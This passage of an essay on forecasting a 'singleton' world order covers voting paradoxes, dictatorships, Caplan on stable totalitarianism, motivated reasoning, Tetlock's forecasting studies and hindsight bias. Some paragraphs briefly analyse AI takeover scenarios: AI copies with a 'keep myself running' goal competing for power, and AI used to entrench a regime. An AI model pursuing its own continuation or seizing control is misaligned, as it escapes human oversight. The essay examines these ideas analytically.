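| 2. These cultures will then form a single agency, so the world will be a singleton. | People whose shared values lead them to act together |
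| 3. A single agency has one will. | A mind with one consistent set of preferences |
| 4. It will therefore follow one plan for preserving itself. | A mind that plans ahead |
| 5. Because it has supreme power, everyone will carry out the plan. | A ruler whose orders are always obeyed |
| 6. The singleton will therefore last forever. | The same ruler |

The meaning first changes between steps 2 and 3. People with the same basic values can still disagree about what to do, and voting does not always turn their preferences into one will. Suppose a world republic has three equally large voting blocs that must rank spending on defense, climate and space.

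| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defense | Climate | Space |
| B | Climate | Space | Defense |
| C | Space | Defense | Climate |

Two of the three blocs prefer defense to climate, two prefer climate to space, and two prefer space to defense. Each bloc has consistent preferences, but the majority's preferences are circular. This is Condorcet's paradox. The republic could still decide by a fixed procedure, but the result might depend on the order of the votes.

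The meaning changes again between steps 4 and 5, because having a plan does not guarantee that people will carry it out. *Singleton*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, says that a singleton could allow diverse forms of organization within itself, but describes these as "guaranteed" to stay within limits. This is stronger than Bostrom's phrase "effective control," because a government can have effective control over taxation even if some people evade their taxes.

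Bostrom's definition requires the power to stop any threat, so a defender of the argument might reply that it already includes stability. Shared values would then not be enough to establish step 2, because the defender would also have to show that the cultures could stop anyone who later rejected those values. The broad meaning makes it easier to argue that a singleton will form, and the strict meaning makes it easier to argue that it will last, but a forecaster has to use the same meaning for both claims. Even under the strict meaning, a singleton that can defeat every threat today might not be able to in five centuries.

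### A federation, a dictatorship and a machine

A world federation whose members have a legal right to secede is not a singleton if they have their own armies and could leave at any time, because it cannot then prevent threats to its supremacy. It might be one if it controls all the weapons and can still regulate any member that leaves. The constitution alone may not show which is the case. The Soviet constitution gave the republics a right to secede, but for decades this meant little because the Communist Party controlled all of them. Once the party's control weakened, the republics could really leave, a change that the constitution did not show.

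The security services in a dictatorship can work against each other even when the state looks unified. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes the model Stalinist state as a triangle, with the leader at the top, the party bureaucracy and official doctrine as its sides, the army as its base, and a smaller triangle of police systems inside. A dictator can use one service to watch another, which makes a coup harder to organize. But the services may then hide information from each other, and each has a reason to act first if it fears the others. When Stalin died in 1953, Lavrentiy Beria controlled the security police, but within four months his colleagues in the leadership had him arrested with the help of army officers. A forecaster who knew only that "the state" controlled the police could not have predicted who would win.

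An AI system with one goal is the best candidate for a truly unitary singleton. Jervis's theory concerns governments, whose officials have careers and rivalries that an AI system need not have. Such a system could also be copied exactly, and it would not have to die and leave its power to an heir. Assuming that it must contain factions because every government does would be the opposite mistake from treating a government as a single mind.

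Identical copies of an AI could still have conflicting interests. Suppose that each copy's goal is "keep myself running." "Myself" refers to a different machine for each copy, so the copies would compete for electricity during a shortage. They would not have this conflict if their goal were to keep as many copies running as possible. But they might still work against each other if they had different information, and copies that learned from different experiences might develop different goals. Distance also makes coordination harder. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so distant copies would have to make many decisions alone.

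The machine might solve these problems by inspecting and repairing its copies. Anyone who claims it would remain unitary should explain how it could do this and what would happen if the inspectors changed too.

### Succession and loyalty in a world dictatorship

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. By "totalitarian" he means a regime that uses extreme brutality to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. He notes that such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that only a small part of their brutality was needed to keep power.

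The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. In extracts from the chapter he published on Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng relaxed control over ordinary life in China after Mao's. Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If it was by accident, future dictators might learn how to make their regimes last longer.

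Caplan's answer depends on succession. A totalitarian regime can outlive its founder only if the next leaders are equally committed to it. While free countries exist, however, the regime must allow potential leaders some contact with them to avoid falling dangerously behind, and this contact exposes those leaders to ideas that weaken their commitment. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could isolate its future leaders completely. Caplan therefore considers movement toward world government the main political danger, and he is most worried about technology that would solve the succession problem.

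Caplan's argument gives a mechanism for stability rather than assuming that a dictatorship has one will. But successors may also change course for reasons other than outside influence. Mao purged Deng twice, so Deng had personal reasons to want a less dangerous system. Caplan himself offers another explanation in a later Econlib post, where he argues that revolutions select bloodthirsty risk-takers who truly believe in the cause, and that conditions are unlikely to improve until the whole founding generation has died. If the heirs of a world dictatorship rose by a different route, they might be less fanatical even without outside influence. These explanations are hard to separate because the historical evidence comes from a few regimes, all of which had foreign rivals.

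AI might solve the problem of succession. *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (Clare, 2024), a report for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that a regime could encode its ideology and objectives in a lasting AI system. Such a system would not need an heir in the ordinary sense, but the regime would still have to prevent its officials from changing or disobeying the system. Clare considers global domination by a single totalitarian power unlikely.

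Caplan recalled on Econlib (2008) that he had put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5 percent. This combines the probability that such a government will form with the probability that it will last. If he gave its formation a 10 percent chance, his estimate implies that half of such governments would last at least a thousand years, but if he gave it 50 percent, only one in ten would. These are very different views about stability, and we can't tell from the combined estimate which he holds.

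### The bureaucracy stereotype

Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the faults of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity, lack of imagination, inefficiency, micromanagement and a tendency to expand its own powers. He grants that some singletons would have these faults, and that some would need costly extra layers of administration. But a superintelligent machine might do little more than guarantee security, and those living under it might barely notice it. It might even increase the diversity of its society if this helped it achieve its goals.

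The stereotype is more reasonable for some singletons than for others. Existing bureaucracies would be good evidence about how a world government with millions of officials might work, but much weaker evidence about a machine that did the administration itself. A singleton that does not fit the stereotype is not necessarily desirable, since an efficient singleton with bad goals could do more harm than an inefficient one.

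The same argument can both exaggerate and underestimate a government's competence. In Caplan's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a reader asks how a government that is inefficient at everything else could run an efficient Thought Police. Caplan agrees that Orwell made his secret police implausibly efficient. In the novel they seem to make only one clear mistake, arresting a loyal party member, whereas real totalitarian regimes heavily persecute even their loyal followers. Such persecution affects a regime's stability because officials whose loyalty does not protect them have a reason to conspire. But governments are not equally competent at everything. A regime might run its farms badly and its prisons well because it gives the prisons more money and attention. A forecaster who expects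 a regime to be better at some tasks than others should explain why.

### Do people think more abstractly about the distant future?

Construal-level theory may explain why people oversimplify future world orders. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, unlikely, or socially remote. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A guest may think about love and well-dressed people a year beforehand, but about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel the day before.

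The economist Robin Hanson has applied the theory to forecasting. On his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, he argues that people picture the distant future in broad categories, with few details and too much confidence in simple theories. If he is right, people could easily reduce a future of competing ministries, armies and courts to "humanity" or "the AI".

Recent replications have cast doubt on the underlying theory. Calderon and colleagues tested it with 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories. One experiment repeated a 1998 study in which people imagined doing 19 activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, they chose between a concrete and an abstract description, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. The original study had 32 participants and found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations between the two groups. In the replication, people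 chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations.

The researchers found no clear effect of distance in space or of likelihood. Contrary to the prediction, people thought less abstractly about a person unlike themselves, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions sounding more positive.

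*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected studies with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals, and 19 failed to replicate. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) statistically analyzed published studies and concluded that they offered no credible evidence for the effect, before the 78-laboratory project had collected its data.

Defenders of the theory dispute the large replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply, argues that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language used, and that some materials were confusing or badly translated. It reports an effect of distance in time both in a reanalysis of some of the data and in a new study. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also questions the measurements, but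 proposes that researchers reconsider how they revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of simply declaring success or failure.

The effect of time may be real but small. The replication compared tomorrow with next year, so it does not show how people think about the year 2300, and it included no questions about governments. Even if people think about the distant future abstractly, they need not imagine a world order as having a single will. Construal-level theory therefore only weakly supports the claim that forecasters exaggerate the unity of a singleton. A critic can check a particular forecast more directly by looking for the people and institutions it leaves out.

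### Naming who decides, who enforces and who could defect

A forecaster can guard against these errors by stating who makes decisions in a proposed singleton, who enforces them, and who could defect, for example by leaving, refusing orders or seizing control.

| Proposed singleton | Who decides? | Who enforces? | Who could defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World federation | An elected assembly | A federal army | Member governments and army commanders |
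| World dictatorship | The ruler and later the successor | The army and several police services | Generals, police chiefs and rival heirs |
| AI with many copies | One copy or all of them together | Copies that control weapons and computers | Copies whose goals have changed |
| Shared moral code | The people who follow it | Followers who favor one another | People who can cheat without being noticed |

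The forecaster should then ask what each possible defector could gain and who would stop them. "The singleton" is not an adequate answer, because it treats the whole system as one actor again. In a dictatorship, the army might stop a police chief who defected, but the forecaster would then have to explain why the army would obey and what would happen if its commander supported the police. For a single machine with no copies, the forecaster might find no internal defectors, but should still ask whether people could damage or reprogram it.

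Researchers do not appear to have tested whether this exercise improves forecasts of political stability. The exercise could also introduce a bias, since support theory predicts that naming several ways for a singleton to collapse can make collapse seem more likely. The forecaster should therefore also list reasons people might remain loyal. Soldiers in a world dictatorship may obey because they believe in its ideology, earn good pay, or do not know which fellow soldiers would join a revolt.

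## Hopes, fears and interests that shape forecasts

Most people who write about a singleton have a stake in it. Some have campaigned for a world federation, some dread a world tyranny, and some work for governments or companies that might control a singleton or lose their power to one. These motives can affect which evidence they look for and how closely they examine it. The resulting biases add to errors that people with no stake can also make, such as misjudging a detailed scenario or picturing a world parliament as a single mind.

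### How a wish affects reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished between an accuracy goal, which is to reach the right answer whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer. "Motivated reasoning" usually refers to reasoning with a directional goal. Kunda argued that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and search their memories for facts and rules that support it. They don't notice that they would have remembered different facts if they had wanted the opposite conclusion. If they can't build a reasonable case, they often accept the unwelcome answer.

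One result is biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that agrees with them and demand much more of evidence that doesn't. Kunda describes a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side was more critical of the study that contradicted it, objecting, for example, to a small sample or a missing control, and became more extreme in its attitudes. The objections were sensible in themselves, but people raised them because of a study's conclusion rather than its methods.

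The experimenters supplied the criticisms and counterarguments, so the experiment does not show that people would have thought of them on their own. Before seeing any criticisms, both sides moved toward the conclusion of whichever study they had just read.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe two explanations of this double standard. People may think harder about unwelcome evidence, or they may apply different rules to it. An experiment that Kunda reviews fits the second explanation. People are told that a witness saw a green taxi in a hit-and-run accident, and they estimate how likely it is that the taxi was green. They usually ignore how common green taxis are. When the researchers asked people to answer as the lawyer for the green taxi company, they used this base rate and gave much lower estimates when green taxis were rare.

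Forecasters of a world state could also choose a reference class that gives the answer they want. Someone who dislikes the idea can count the years without a world state, while someone who likes it can count the regions that a single state has unified. Forecasters can check for this bias by asking whether they would still use the same class if it gave the opposite answer.

According to Hutmacher and colleagues, motivated reasoning seems most common when evidence is ambiguous, and feedback from everyday life limits it. For example, people who overrate their athletic talent discover their mistake the next time they race. Forecasts of a singleton lack both clear evidence and quick feedback to correct them.

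The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps. In some studies, people with stronger scientific reasoning show less of the bias, while in others they use their ability to defend what they already think. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan notes that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they want its conclusion to be true.

### Different motives, opposite forecasts

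Wishful thinking makes people judge an outcome more likely because they want it. In an early study that Kunda reviews, children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. They knew how many pictures the pack contained and took this into account, but more of them expected a picture when pictures won a point than when pictures lost one.

The effect of fear is harder to predict. In two studies, researchers invented a risky enzyme deficiency and told some students they had it. These students rated the deficiency as less serious, and the test for it as less accurate, than students told they didn't have it. They may have been denying a threat, though they may also have doubted the test because they had good reason to think they were healthy. People who dread a world tyranny could similarly persuade themselves that it is impossible.

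Forecasters who fear a singleton could exaggerate its probability because they think a false alarm would do less harm than a missed warning. A 2 percent chance of a permanent tyranny may justify serious precautions, but someone who raises the estimate to 20 percent to get attention has treated a reason to take precautions as evidence that the tyranny is more likely.

People who benefit from the existing order may come to regard it as permanent. Group loyalty can have a similar effect, because a prediction may reveal which side someone is on. According to a 1992 essay in Time, "one-worlder" was by 1950 a term of derision for people suspected of being naive or secretly communist. People who expected a world government therefore had a reason to keep quiet about it.

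Reputation also mattered in AI research. In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, AI researcher Andrew Critch recalls that as late as 2018 academics were very reluctant to acknowledge that AI might threaten human existence, because they were afraid of looking weird.

An interest in a job, a budget or a grant can bias a forecast in either direction. The table below lists some ways motives could affect the forecasts of five groups.

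| Group | Why they might overestimate a singleton | Why they might underestimate one |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of world federation | They hope for one and have spent years working for it | They don't want to think about singletons that are dictatorships |
| Opponents who fear tyranny | They want others to take the danger seriously | They find it comforting to think that states will always resist |
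| National strategists | A rival's bid for world domination would justify a larger budget | Their careers depend on competition between states |
| AI developers | They would like their own work to decide the future | They expect to keep control of whatever they build |
| Researchers who imagine their own values in control | They look forward to the result | They overlook singletons with other values |

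None of these motives shows that a particular person is biased. Critch discusses some of them in AI developers, drawing on biases that he considered well replicated. One is the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their chance of success, and he cites a meta-analysis of 53 experiments on it. Another is escalation of commitment, which means continuing with a failing plan. A team that has built a powerful system might keep trying to make it safe when it should switch to a different design. Software teams do seem prone to this, but most of Critch's evidence comes from other groups. He also notes that overestimating a technology's risks would deprive humanity of its benefits. He was less concerned about this in AI because its researchers were well funded and generally optimistic.

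The last group in the table misjudges the quality of a singleton as well as its probability. Anyone who imagines a singleton has to give it goals, and the easiest goals to imagine are one's own. But a real singleton's goals would depend on who won control of it. If four possible winners are equally likely and a researcher expects a good outcome from only one of them, the chance of a good singleton is 25 percent, no matter how good that outcome would be.

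Supporters and opponents of a world state can reduce the confusion by arguing separately about what is likely and what is good. In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi argues in one part that a democratic world state could come about and last without becoming a despotism, and in another that it would be desirable. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* is about desirability. It argues that dissident minorities would have more serious problems under a world government than in existing states, and that governments would no longer have to compete for businesses and workers. If this is right, people have a reason to oppose a world government, but we learn little from it about whether they will succeed.

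### Who wants a world government, and what kind

Scholars have often assumed that most people reject world government. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested this by surveying about 42,000 people in 17 countries with 54 percent of the world's population. The main surveys ran between 2018 and 2021. Each person was randomly assigned one version of the proposal. Some read only about "a world government." Others read about a democratic one, one that would deal with global issues and leave everything else to national governments, or one with both features. People answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

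| Proposed world government | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---:|---:|
| No details given | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Focused on COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and focused on COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

The researchers asked about COVID-19 only in the ten countries they surveyed in 2021, so the small differences between those rows and the others may come from the choice of countries.

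In the United States, 70 percent opposed a world government when given no details, and 55 percent opposed one described as democratic and focused on global issues. In every other country surveyed, a majority supported the second version, from 56 percent in Russia to 82 percent in the most favorable countries. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that writers who assumed worldwide opposition may have generalized from America. That assumption is an error of fact, and a critic can point it out without knowing what those writers wanted.

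Support for a world government was generally higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. This fits the idea that people favor a world government when their country would gain from it, but it also fits other explanations, such as a hope for freedoms that their government denies them. These national characteristics overlap too much for the survey to separate their effects cleanly.

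The survey measured people's preferences but not how likely they thought a world government was, so it cannot show that anyone's forecast was biased. To look for wishful thinking, researchers would have to ask the same people about both, and even then a correlation would have several possible explanations. People who approved of the proposal did not necessarily approve of a singleton. Ghassim and Pauli described a government with "the right and the power" to deal with global issues but did not say whether it could defeat a member state that rebelled.

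### A hundred-year bet from 1992

The journalist Strobe Talbott wrote the Time essay that recalled the derision of "one-worlders". It appeared a month after the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Talbott, who called himself an optimist, bet that within a hundred years nationhood as people knew it would be obsolete and all states would recognize a single global authority. He joked that the long deadline gave the world time for setbacks and himself time to be out of the betting game.

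Like Bostrom, he saw a long trend toward larger political units, and he thought the wars of the twentieth century had made conflict too costly. He described the International Monetary Fund and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as early versions of ministries for a united world. He considered the recent collapse of the Soviet Union and the ongoing breakup of Yugoslavia as contrary evidence, but thought the breakup of the Soviet empire might belong to "the old business of history."

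Talbott's essay is useful because its forecast has a deadline, 2092, and because he stated his hopes openly. To check it for a double standard, a reader can ask whether he would have dismissed a merger of states as easily as a breakup. He may have had good reasons for treating them differently, since breakups of empires must end once no empires are left.

International institutions have both strengthened and weakened since 1992. The World Trade Organization replaced the weaker General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1995, but it has had no working appeals court since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. The European Union has gained many members and lost the United Kingdom. None of this settles the bet, and in 2092 people could still disagree about what counts as "recognizing" a global authority.

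### Experts with one big theory

Talbott's bet was a single forecast, whereas Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on tens of thousands, collected over nearly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were less accurate than those of simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past.

The experts' accuracy depended more on their style of thinking than on whether they were on the political left or right. Using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock called experts who explain most events with one large theory "hedgehogs", and those who combine many smaller ideas and more readily admit exceptions "foxes". The foxes were more accurate. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own fields, perhaps because they knew enough to make a case for whatever their theory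 predicted.

When forecasts failed, experts protected their theories by saying that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, that an outside shock had intervened, or that the conditions for the forecast had never been met. Experts whose forecasts had come true were much less likely to wonder whether they had just been lucky. Kunda describes a similar asymmetry among sports fans. When researchers reminded fans about a fluke in the game, fans of the losing team regained faith in their team, but the reminder hardly affected fans of the winners.

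Some of these excuses may have been true, so Tetlock recalculated the scores in ways that gave the hedgehogs credit for them. The foxes' lead shrank but did not disappear. People weren't randomly assigned to become foxes or hedgehogs, so something other than thinking style may explain the difference in accuracy.

The forecasts Tetlock studied covered years, not centuries, but the excuses he lists are a useful warning for anyone with a grand theory of world unification. Someone who predicts a singleton without a deadline can always say it will still happen later. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down in advance which developments would lower the estimate, and by how much.

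### Shared assumptions in a small field

A whole field can also share a theory, and Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise existential-risk studies for this in *Democratising Risk*. The field examines threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Bostrom helped found it, and much of the writing on singletons comes from people connected with it.

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant outlook in existential risk studies the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism (the view that going beyond human biology is valuable), total utilitarianism (the view that we should make the total sum of well-being as large as possible) and strong longtermism (the view that in some situations we should choose whatever is best for the distant future). They argue that few people share these views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians.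 The main research centers are concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and wealthy donors supply much of the field's funding.

More seriously, they charge that these values enter the analysis of risk. Bostrom counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By this definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as nuclear extinction would. A reader who sees only the total "existential risk" can't tell how much of it comes from outcomes they would welcome.

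Cremer and Kemp also object that the field often assumes that people cannot stop the development of powerful technologies. They point out that after the United States used weather modification in the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed further research. The assumption matters for the singleton hypothesis because a central authority may look necessary if separate states can't prevent dangerous inventions. Effective treaty bans would weaken that reason for expecting a singleton.

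One objection to Cremer and Kemp's argument is that few researchers hold all three views. They answer that they are describing an ideal type, a simplified model of an outlook that people share to different degrees. Another objection is that the topic matters to people with other moral theories. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, appeals to duties between generations and to the virtues of a civilization. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but think the case for strong longtermism outside utilitarianism is weak. A third objection is that scholars are only exploring ideas. Cremer and Kemp respond that the field's work has already reached the United Nations and the British government.

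Cremer and Kemp also concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct. Donors liking a conclusion doesn't show that their money produced it, since they may fund researchers who already agree with them. Cremer and Kemp have preferences of their own, including more democratic control and more willingness to ban dangerous technology. The same test applies to them, which means asking whether their factual claims about bans would convince someone who disliked bans. Their strongest objections are the ones people can check without examining anyone's motives, such as the objections to an ambiguous definition or to the assumption that a technology can't be stopped.

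### From a motive to a bias

If people who want a singleton assign it a higher probability, their belief may have caused their preference instead of the other way around. Hutmacher and colleagues explain that psychologists have trouble separating preference from belief because people usually already believe what they want to be true. A person who rejects unwelcome evidence may therefore simply be comparing it with earlier evidence.

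Researchers can partly separate the effects of wishes from those of beliefs. In one study, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article, showed no such difference. In a 2024 study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study whose results only some of them knew. Both their beliefs and their wishes contributed to biased judgments.

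Even when a motive has influenced a forecast, the forecast may be right. The motive affects how much we learn from hearing it. If we start with some odds that a world state will form by 2200, and then hear an expert predict one, the new odds are

new odds = old odds × P(the expert predicts it, if it will form) / P(the expert predicts it, if it won't)

Discovering that a forecaster has a motive for a prediction is a reason to ignore it, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose we start with a 20 percent probability that a world state will form, or odds of 1 to 4. A careful expert might predict a world state 80 percent of the time if one will form and 20 percent of the time if not. The expert's prediction multiplies the odds by 4, which raises our estimate to 50 percent. An enthusiast might predict one 90 percent of the time if it will form and 80 percent of the time if it won't. That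 prediction multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which raises our estimate to 22 percent. Even if the enthusiast would predict a world state in every case, our estimate stays at 20 percent.

The calculation applies when we have to take someone's word. If an enthusiast gives an argument, we can check its premises and logic ourselves, and the enthusiast's motive doesn't affect whether the argument is valid. The motive can still be a reason to look for evidence the enthusiast left out, because every step in an argument may be correct even when the choice of evidence is one-sided.

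Accusations of motive are also too easy to make. As the table of motives shows, a critic can find reasons for almost any group to either overestimate or underestimate a singleton. An explanation that fits every forecast doesn't help us identify the bad ones. Kahan, in Discover, shares Yudkowsky's concern that people may look for bias only in their opponents.

### Considering the opposite, disclosing preferences and dividing the work

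Telling people to be objective does little by itself. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with two kinds of instructions. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The first group remained biased, but the second showed no clear bias, and their views did not become more extreme.

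Kunda's account suggests why "consider the opposite" worked better. Wanting to be accurate helps only people who know a better way to reason, and the instruction gave them one. When forecasting a singleton, someone who accepts a study showing that states have grown larger over time should imagine that the same data and methods had shown them shrinking. If the forecaster would then object that the early population figures were guesses, that objection also applies to the real study. The experiment involved students judging studies in one session, so it is weaker evidence about scholars who have defended a theory for decades.

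Kunda reviews experiments in which people showed less bias when they knew they would have to justify their views to others, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. This is a reason for forecasters to recruit reviewers with opposing views before starting work. But in another experiment, accountability made people give more weight to irrelevant information.

When writers disclose a preference, readers know where to look for errors. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's explicit commitment to technological maturity to vaguer definitions because readers can more easily reject a value they can see. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, names AI companies among the groups that might use AI to seize power, and admits that this is awkward for him to say. Readers can take his position into account, but they can't tell from the admission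 whether his estimate of the danger is too high or too low.

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct enough for their exaggeration. A forecaster of singletons should therefore disclose interests and also give reasons and data that readers can check.

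Having different people estimate probabilities and judge values is a stronger safeguard. One group could estimate the probability of a world federation, a world dictatorship and a machine singleton, and another could judge how good or bad each would be. The first group would not know which outcomes the sponsor hoped for, and the second would judge each outcome as if it had already happened. Cremer and Kemp similarly recommend separating the study of catastrophes from the ethics of what makes a future good or bad.

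The separation can't be complete, because forecasters have their own hopes even if nobody tells them the sponsor's, and someone has to use values to decide which outcomes are worth studying. To get a probability for a *good* singleton, the second group would have to define "good" precisely, for instance as people being able to remove their rulers peacefully. The first group could then estimate how likely that is.

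## Hindsight, purpose and the selection of historical cases

Much of the evidence about a future singleton comes from historical cases, such as Qin's conquest of China, the growth of Rome and the founding of the United Nations. Forecasters ask what these cases imply for the whole world, but they already know how each one ended and may have chosen it for that reason. Some also see history as moving toward a destination. These biases can distort a forecast even when the forecaster has no stake in the answer.

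### Knowing how things turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more likely or more predictable than it seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003), where he called the effect "creeping determinism".

In one experiment, students in Jerusalem read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as true, so three of them received a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the passage.

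| Ending | Probability given by students who knew no ending | Probability given by students who thought it had happened |
|---|---:|---:|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Telling people that a case had ended a particular way raised the probability they gave that ending in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

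The ending also affected which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." In a second group of students, those who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 out of 7 on average, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. A historian of China may similarly emphasize Qin's strict laws because Qin won. If its southern rival Chu had won, the historian might emphasize Chu's vast territory.

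Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. In Fischhoff's example, someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars, and then hears that they won another, should expect Gurkha victories more often. He therefore ran another experiment in which he told students an ending but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, so the ending should have made no difference. They still gave that ending a probability 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who didn't know it. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who didn't know the ending, the difference was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the 10.8 points in the original experiment.

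Later research suggests that the bias is usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, so knowing the outcome explained about 3 percent of the variation in people's judgments. The effect depended on how familiar people were with the task. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, records one successful replication of the 1975 experiments, with 890 participants, and two failures.

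A modest bias about each step can matter in a long chain of events. Suppose a past unification required five steps, each with a 50 percent chance given the earlier ones. Its probability was about 3 percent, but a historian who overestimates the probability of each step by ten percentage points will put it at about 8 percent. A forecaster who uses such cases to estimate the chance of a future singleton will bring this hindsight bias into the estimate, even though the singleton hasn't formed.

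### Experts and alternative histories

One way to counter hindsight bias is to imagine how events could have gone differently. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock contrasted the historian E. H. Carr, who dismissed such counterfactuals as a parlor game, with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who thought any claim about causes requires one. To say that railroads made America rich, for example, is to claim that it would have been poorer without them.

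In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked professional observers of world politics about "close calls," cases in which a small change could have produced a very different outcome. They also measured how much these experts disliked open questions and how strongly they believed in a covering law, a general rule that explains many cases, such as "States combine against any would-be conqueror." Experts who believed strongly in such a law and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject close calls that challenged their existing explanations.

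These studies were correlational, so the experts' style of thinking may not have caused their answers. An expert might also have good evidence both for a law and against a particular close call. But the finding fits the way Tetlock's hedgehogs defended their theories when forecasts failed.

In one of Tetlock and Lebow's experiments, experts estimated how likely a peaceful or a more violent end to the Cuban missile crisis had been on successive days in October 1962. Some first divided the violent endings into narrower possibilities, such as local or wider fighting and conventional or nuclear war. This unpacking raised the probability they gave to violence, as support theory predicts, even though they knew the crisis had ended peacefully.

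Tetlock and Lebow did not conclude that the higher estimates were correct. Experts who put more effort into exploring alternatives risked giving too much probability to too many of them, and open-minded experts were more prone to this error. Someone studying Qin's victory should therefore ask both why Qin won and how it could have lost, then adjust the probabilities of all the outcomes so that they add up to 100 percent.

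### Trends, mechanisms and purposes

Someone who knows that states have become larger over the past three thousand years may think that history is heading toward a single state. This idea could rest on a trend, a mechanism or a purpose.

A trend is a pattern in past events, and it does not explain why the pattern would continue. A mechanism is a process by which causes produce an effect, as when fear of a neighbor leads a state to buy weapons, which frightens the neighbor into buying more. If we know the mechanism, we can ask what would stop it. An explanation by purpose, which philosophers call teleological, cites the end that events serve, as in the claim that small states merged *so that* humanity could eventually unite.

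People can act for a purpose even if history has none. The founders of the United Nations wanted to prevent another world war, which helps explain what they did. This does not mean that the wars of earlier centuries happened in order to produce the United Nations.

### Wendt's argument for a world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt gives the best-known modern argument that history is moving toward a world state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* called him perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations. His argument depends on seven premises:

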